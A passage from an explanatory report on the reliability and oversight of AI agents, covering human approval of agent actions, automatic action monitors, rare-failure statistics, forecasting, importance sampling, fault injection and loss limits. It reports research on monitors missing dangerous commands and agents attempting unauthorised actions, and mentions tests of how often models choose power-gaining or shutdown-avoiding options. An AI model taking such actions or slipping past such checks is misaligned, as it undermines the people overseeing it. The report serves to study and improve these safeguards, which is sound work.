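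Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most involved AI that gave advice, not agents that acted. Anthropic's test allows a similar comparison for agents. An automatic check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People blocked only six of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People blocked a larger share of the commands that the check caught, and at that rate they would have blocked about 17 of the 116. People and the check may thus have found some of the same commands hard to recognise.

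This test counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automatic check blocks safe ones. Anthropic also sells the product being tested. In a blog note, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

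People can also approve actions that a model has correctly flagged. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and passed ten to the participant, including all seven unauthorised ones. Participants approved 46% of those seven. Blocking everything the model passed on would have prevented all seven, but it would also have stopped three actions that the task required. Participants let most of the necessary actions through. Some may have wanted the extra help, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, so they may not have seen every unauthorised action they approved as a mistake.

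### Asking less often

If people click through hundreds of requests, one remedy is to ask them only about the few that matter. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only irreversible actions needed approval, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need about eight approvals at that rate. At 33 seconds each, these would take under five minutes, compared with more than nine hours for all 1,000.

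But people don't necessarily check requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. Another group in Yan's study first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. These rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unauthorised actions, 20 percentage points less than people who decided on each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Some of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

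Picking out the actions that matter is also hard. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and, several steps later, asks permission to email the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the request looks routine. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction, so a filter that checks one action at a time would miss the problem, as would many reviewers.

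Agents can instead ask for help when they are unsure. How well they choose when to ask greatly affects people's workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, while the other needed them to review 29.6%. The San Francisco blackout shows that agents with the same design can all become unsure at the same time, which limits this approach.

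### Showing people what will change

To test whether better information helps, Hossain and colleagues divided 80 people among four approval screens. Each person judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
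| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect, such as that the attachment contains full invoice data, seemed to help further, but that difference could be due to chance. Stating it made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 of these with either of the two fullest screens.

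The side effects would matter more in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, then over 100,000 requests, people using the best screen would stop about 31 more unsafe requests than people using the short description. They would also reject about 5,800 more harmless ones and take twice as long over each decision.

An interface can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. With the standard display, one person believed an entry in the agent's log that said it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two. The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with this screen, but their accuracy barely improved,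 and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

The importer's accountant should see the original invoice on her screen next to the amount in euros, with the note "kr → Danish kroner (assumed)", so that she can check the assumption that caused the error.

### Time and practice

Even a well-designed screen doesn't help people who have no time to read it, and the trading programs in the Flash Crash placed orders far too fast for anyone to approve each one. Bainbridge argued that when a fault develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. She said that if a reliable automatic response isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. For slower work, designers can give people time to intervene by holding payments, keeping deleted files for a while or letting the agent work on a copy.

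Most tests of when people should check an agent's work have not measured safety. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation midway through a task with confirmation at the end. Its 48 participants preferred to check midway, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Checking midway could stop an error before later steps build on it, but the participants' preference doesn't show that people catch more errors that way.

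Bainbridge suggested that operators practise by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. She cautioned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. After Air France 447 crashed, the BEA recommended more training in manual flying at high altitude, including how to handle stalls.

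The experiments on agent approvals haven't tested such training. Airport scanners sometimes add a fake image of a weapon to a bag to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. The importer could plant fake invoices in the same way, as long as software blocks any payment on them. But Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep its operator alert, since the operator would stop trusting the computer. The accountant should therefore know that some invoices are tests, and learn the result right after each one.

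### Measuring where a person helps

The most useful experiment would compare four arrangements on the same work: no check, a person, an automatic check, and both. Researchers would plant errors at a realistic rate, count the errors that got through and the correct actions that were blocked, and measure the time people spent. The main result would be how many errors people catch that the automatic check misses, because a person could have a high overall catch rate and still add almost nothing to the automatic check.

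The importer could run a small version of this test by planting invoices with the wrong currency among the accountant's approvals. Each day, it would randomly send her either 10 or 90 requests, and either show or hide the original invoice. If she caught most of the errors on quiet days but few on busy ones, the importer should send her fewer requests. If seeing the original invoice made a larger difference, it should first add the invoice to her screen. If she missed the errors under all conditions, the importer would need a different safeguard for currency errors, even if she is useful for noticing things that aren't recorded in any software.

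## Can rare failures be measured or predicted in advance?

Planting false invoices shows how often the accountant misses the kinds of mistake the importer has thought of. It doesn't show how often the whole system will make a wrong payment, or whether a kind of mistake that nobody planted will appear next year. If a failure happens once in 100,000 invoices, even a long test may not include it.

### What a clean test proves

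A failure with a one-in-100,000 chance per run will happen about ten times in a million runs, but a test of 1,000 runs has only a 1% chance of showing it. A test without failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after such a test, which is about 3/n because ln(0.05) is about −3.

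After 1,000 clean runs, the importer could therefore be 95% confident that fewer than three runs in 1,000 fail. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. One failure in 30,000 runs would raise the upper limit on the rate to about one in 6,300.

The importer handles 20,000 invoices a year, so reaching 30,000 would take 18 months, and the developer would probably replace the model in that time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its data or its tools change, and that companies must then retest the affected parts. If the count restarted every three months, it would never pass 5,000 invoices, and the limit would never fall below about one in 1,700. The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so it may not hold for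 a new supplier with an unusual invoice format.

Repeating the same cases doesn't solve this problem. Running 1,000 invoices 30 times each produces 30,000 runs, but none of them will include a kind of invoice that was missing from the original 1,000. The formula also assumes that runs are independent trials, and Khanal and colleagues found that repeated runs of agents don't behave that way. Finally, a run should count as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure, but the Gothenburg payment would have been wrongly counted as clean.

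### When a few events carry most of the loss

A failure rate also leaves out how much each failure costs. Losses have a thin tail if very large ones are so rare that they hardly affect the total, and a heavy tail if a few huge losses make up much of it. The table compares two invented systems whose errors cost an average of €100. Losses in the first column follow an exponential distribution, and those in the second follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, a standard model of heavy tails.

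| | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per error | €100 | €100 |
| Median loss | €69 | €17 |
| Errors costing over €1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 176 |
| Errors costing over €10,000 | practically none | 1 in 2,200 |
| Share of total loss from the costliest 1% of errors | 6% | 66% |

After 200 errors, a company with the thin-tailed system would know its average loss quite well. A company with the heavy-tailed system would usually have seen an average well below €100, because its record would be missing the very large losses that raise the true average. The heavy-tailed system would therefore look safer until one of those losses occurred.

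Pan and colleagues think that agents' failures are often heavy-tailed, with most harmless but some catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and disastrous 1% of the time would get a good average. Its separate safety score can still understate rare catastrophes, because it counts the most serious violations as only four times as bad as the mildest.

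### Forecasting from the worst test cases

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses the largest recorded events, such as floods, to estimate how severe even rarer ones will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Any question has some probability of drawing a harmful answer from a model, even if the first hundred answers are harmless. The researchers estimated this probability for each question in a test set, mostly by calculating how likely the model was to write one particular harmful text. They then forecast the probability for the worst question in a much larger set.

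Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten worst test questions and extended it to predict failures among larger numbers of questions. If p is the probability that a question produces the failure, the worst questions' scores on the scale −ln(−ln p) rise in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. Suppose the worst question in 100 fails with probability 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably see no failure. But the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and extending the line means assuming that it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in questions. The worst question in 10,000 should then fail about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

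In tests with questions about dangerous substances, the forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts missed the worst probability by an average of five percentage points, but a model that chooses an option on a test won't necessarily act that way.

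Jones and colleagues extrapolated to sets at most 1,000 times as large as the test set, and they drew both sets from the same source. Extrapolating further is riskier, as the 20-fold disagreement over agents' 99% time horizons showed. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real users' prompts from a collection of toxic messages, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts.

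One cause of such errors is a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a simple simulated agent that crosses a grid to a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. A test of 96 layouts usually included none of the trapped ones, while a deployment of 1,920 included about three. No forecaster who sees only ordinary layouts can predict the worst case if performance on them is a poor guide to performance on trapped ones.

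Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the agent until its worst results match the forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 on new layouts and also improved the agent's worst result. Simply training the agent to perform better reduced the error about as much, although the new method did better once the researchers also corrected the remaining bias in the forecasts. Both methods needed trapped layouts in the training set, so someone had to know beforehand that such layouts existed.

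### Making rare failures common

Testers can also make rare cases more common in a simulation and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car on one trip in 10,000. A simulator can make this happen on one trip in 100 and count each resulting crash as a hundredth of a crash. If 100,000 simulated trips produce 20 such crashes, the estimate is 0.2 crashes per 100,000 trips, or one in 500,000. If pedestrians had stepped out at the natural rate, the same number of trips would probably have produced no such crash.

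Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a similar method on language models. They sampled answers from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and gave less weight to answers that the original model was less likely to write. This matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

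These estimates depended heavily on wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one question harmfully, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which used tricks. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them more often. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish separately, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller of the two models, 95% were typically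 within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

Long chains make this correction harder because the corrections for each step multiply together. If the altered model makes each of 100 choices 10% more likely than the original would, the combined correction is a factor of nearly 14,000. A few runs with very large corrections can then dominate the estimate.

The altered model may also make only one of several possible failures more common. The 2026 post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method for a small model. A reader objected that if the original model could call a user a "numbskull" or a "buffoon", and the altered version made only "numbskull" more common, the method would badly underestimate how often the original insults people.

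Another approach calculates a tiny probability by multiplying larger ones. *SCARCE* (2026) describes the classical version, called subset simulation. Suppose the importer's reading agent gets the currency wrong on one invoice in 1,000, a fifth of these errors get past the software, and the accountant approves 5% of those that reach her. One invoice in 100,000 then leads to a wrong payment, and the importer can measure each of the three rates with a few thousand cases or fewer. This requires knowing the stages that lead to a failure, although *SCARCE* tries to learn them from data. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use signals inside the model to spot unfinished outputs that seem to be heading for the failure, and devote more of the computation to continuing those.

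It is unclear how well these methods work for an agent that takes hundreds of actions. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason at length, and Yang and colleagues tested two models, the larger of which had only 2.6 billion parameters. Both methods also need access to the model's weights, which customers of the leading AI companies don't have.

### Injecting faults

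Fault injection means breaking something on purpose and watching what the system does. It needs no access to the model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper by Princeton researchers, tested 15 models on customer service and general assistance tasks and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most of the models kept nearly all of their accuracy. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused many of them more trouble. But the injected faults included timeouts and error messages, which Kraishan's agents noticed much more often than plausible wrong values.

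Injecting faults measures how often an agent mishandles them, but not how often they occur. Predicting the failure rate requires both numbers. If the importer's agents mishandle 5% of timeouts, and its logs show that timeouts affect one invoice in 1,000, timeouts will spoil about one invoice in 20,000.

Fault injection is particularly useful for finding failures caused by combinations of faults. Two independent faults that each affect one run in 1,000 will coincide, on average, once in a million runs. If testers inject each fault independently in 20% of runs, the two will coincide in one run out of 25. This makes fault injection one of the few practical ways to look for interaction failures, such as the AWS race condition, before they happen. Testers still have to choose which faults to inject, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

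### Incident and near-miss reports

Companies can also learn from past failures. A good incident report describes what failed, why and what changed afterwards, so that others can check for the same problem. But incident reports alone don't give a failure rate, because ten reported incidents could come from 1,000 runs or from ten million. Pan and colleagues therefore want reports to include exposure, meaning how much the system was used, in units such as hours of work or tool calls.

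Pan and colleagues show that the way failures are counted and analyzed can change the conclusions, using data on self-driving cars that four companies tested on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies reported 479 disengagements, in which a car left self-driving mode, usually without a crash. The companies ranked differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile. A simple analysis also suggested that Waymo's rate was slowly falling. But the events were more clustered than independent events would be, and once the researchers allowed for this, the decline could have been due to chance. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI did fall.

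Disengagements resemble near misses, which are much more common than accidents and so provide evidence sooner. The importer could count every currency error the accountant catches. A rise from two a month to ten would be a warning even if no wrong payment had gone out. However, near misses predict accidents only while the safeguards keep working equally well. If the accountant became less attentive, she would catch fewer errors and more wrong payments would go out.

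### Systematic or random?

How to allocate test runs depends on whether an agent fails every time on certain cases or occasionally on all of them. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked several models the same questions at least 30 times each and split their errors into bias, the error that remains in a model's average answer, and variance, the scatter around that average. If an agent always misreads "kr" as Danish kroner, its error is all bias, while an agent that picks a different currency each time has mostly variance.

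The share of the models' error that came from variance (random rather than systematic error) grew as they reasoned longer and took more actions, on both science questions and software repairs. Variance was also higher in the longer attempts at any given question, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because harder tasks take longer. These longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the share from variance stayed level or grew with model size, though that trend was noisy.

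Random errors are easier to remove than bias. Averaging answers from OpenAI's o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. If 60% of an agent's error is variance, averaging ten answers removes 54% of the error, and no number of answers removes more than 60%. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo an action and try again. However, copies of the agent can vote on an action before it is taken, as they did in MAKER.

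Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of very capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear correct answers, and they saw no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They warn that bias, or consistent error, could dominate where such a mismatch exists.

The Princeton researchers measured consistency more directly. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for all 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models tended to take the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Overall reliability,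 which also included robustness and how well models predicted their own success, improved moderately over that period in customer service and barely at all on the general-assistant tasks.

Even so, many failures are systematic, like GPT-5's on the METR tasks it never solved. To find such failures, the importer should test as many different invoices as possible, since rerunning one only repeats the same error. Repeated runs help find random failures, because an invoice that passed yesterday may fail today.

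An agent could also help by predicting its own failures. Recent models' stated confidence matches their overall success rate better than earlier models' did. But an agent that is right on 90% of invoices and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its reports still don't help the accountant find the wrong ones. The Princeton study found that models' ability to tell their successes from their failures had generally improved on customer service tasks but not on general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

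### Failures that nobody has listed

A misread currency is a rare failure of a known kind, so the importer can define it, search for it and estimate how often it happens. The importer can't do this for kinds of failure that nobody has imagined, and the methods differ in how much they help with those.

| Method | Rare failures of a known kind | Kinds that nobody has listed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting clean runs | Bounds the rate at about 3/n | Included, if they occur in ordinary work and someone would notice |
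| Extreme value forecasting | Can reach beyond the test set | Missed |
| Importance sampling | Reaches one in a billion on small models | Missed, though it may reveal new routes to a known failure |
| Fault injection | Shows how the system handles each fault | Can reveal unexpected reactions to a listed fault |
| Incident reports | Give rates if they record exposure | Found, but only after the first case |

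Counting clean runs is the crudest method, but it covers more unlisted kinds of failure than the sophisticated methods do, because testers don't have to define the failure in advance. However, it can't measure very low failure rates. Incident reports reveal new kinds of failure, but only after each has happened once, as in Wu's personal-assistant system.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) distinguishes estimating how often a rare event occurs from exploring what such events look like. Exploration could reveal forms that nobody expected. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and proposes estimating the risk of catastrophic behaviour without first finding an input that causes it. That would help with unforeseen inputs, but someone would still have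 to define the behaviour.

Lawmakers face the same difficulty. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, object that this definition largely leaves out the unpredictable, cascading risks of connected systems. They want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, even with little information, because by the time a cascade is well understood it may be too late to stop it. Acting early will sometimes restrict a system that would have caused no harm.

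### Limiting the damage

It may be possible to limit the losses from a failure even if nobody can predict it. In the heavy-tailed example above, capping every loss at €1,000 would reduce the average loss from €100 to about €43, without reducing the number of errors or requiring anyone to know their cause. The same cap would make almost no difference to the thin-tailed system, so limits are most useful for heavy-tailed losses, which are also the hardest to predict.

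Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's but giving it no more authority than an untrusted program. The agent should get only the permissions its task requires, and separate software that it can't alter should check each action that affects the outside world. They also recommend isolation, rollback and a response that grows with the danger, from extra logging to a pause, a request for human approval or a complete shutdown.

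Some losses can't be capped. A limit on payments, for example, doesn't stop a price list from leaking. A limit on single payments also doesn't limit their total. If the importer capped each payment at €1,000, a fault that affected all 400 invoices in a week could still cost €400,000, so the importer would need a weekly limit as well. And limits that protect each company may not protect the economy. If 10,000 companies each capped their losses at €10,000 but used the same model, one shared flaw could cost them €100 million in one morning.

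Tight limits also stop useful work, such as an unusually large but correct payment. Loose limits may do little, and any limit can fail silently, as Knight Capital's did. But a limit is much easier to test than an agent. The importer can't list every way its agents might overpay a supplier, but it can order an overpayment from a test account every week and check that the bank refuses it.
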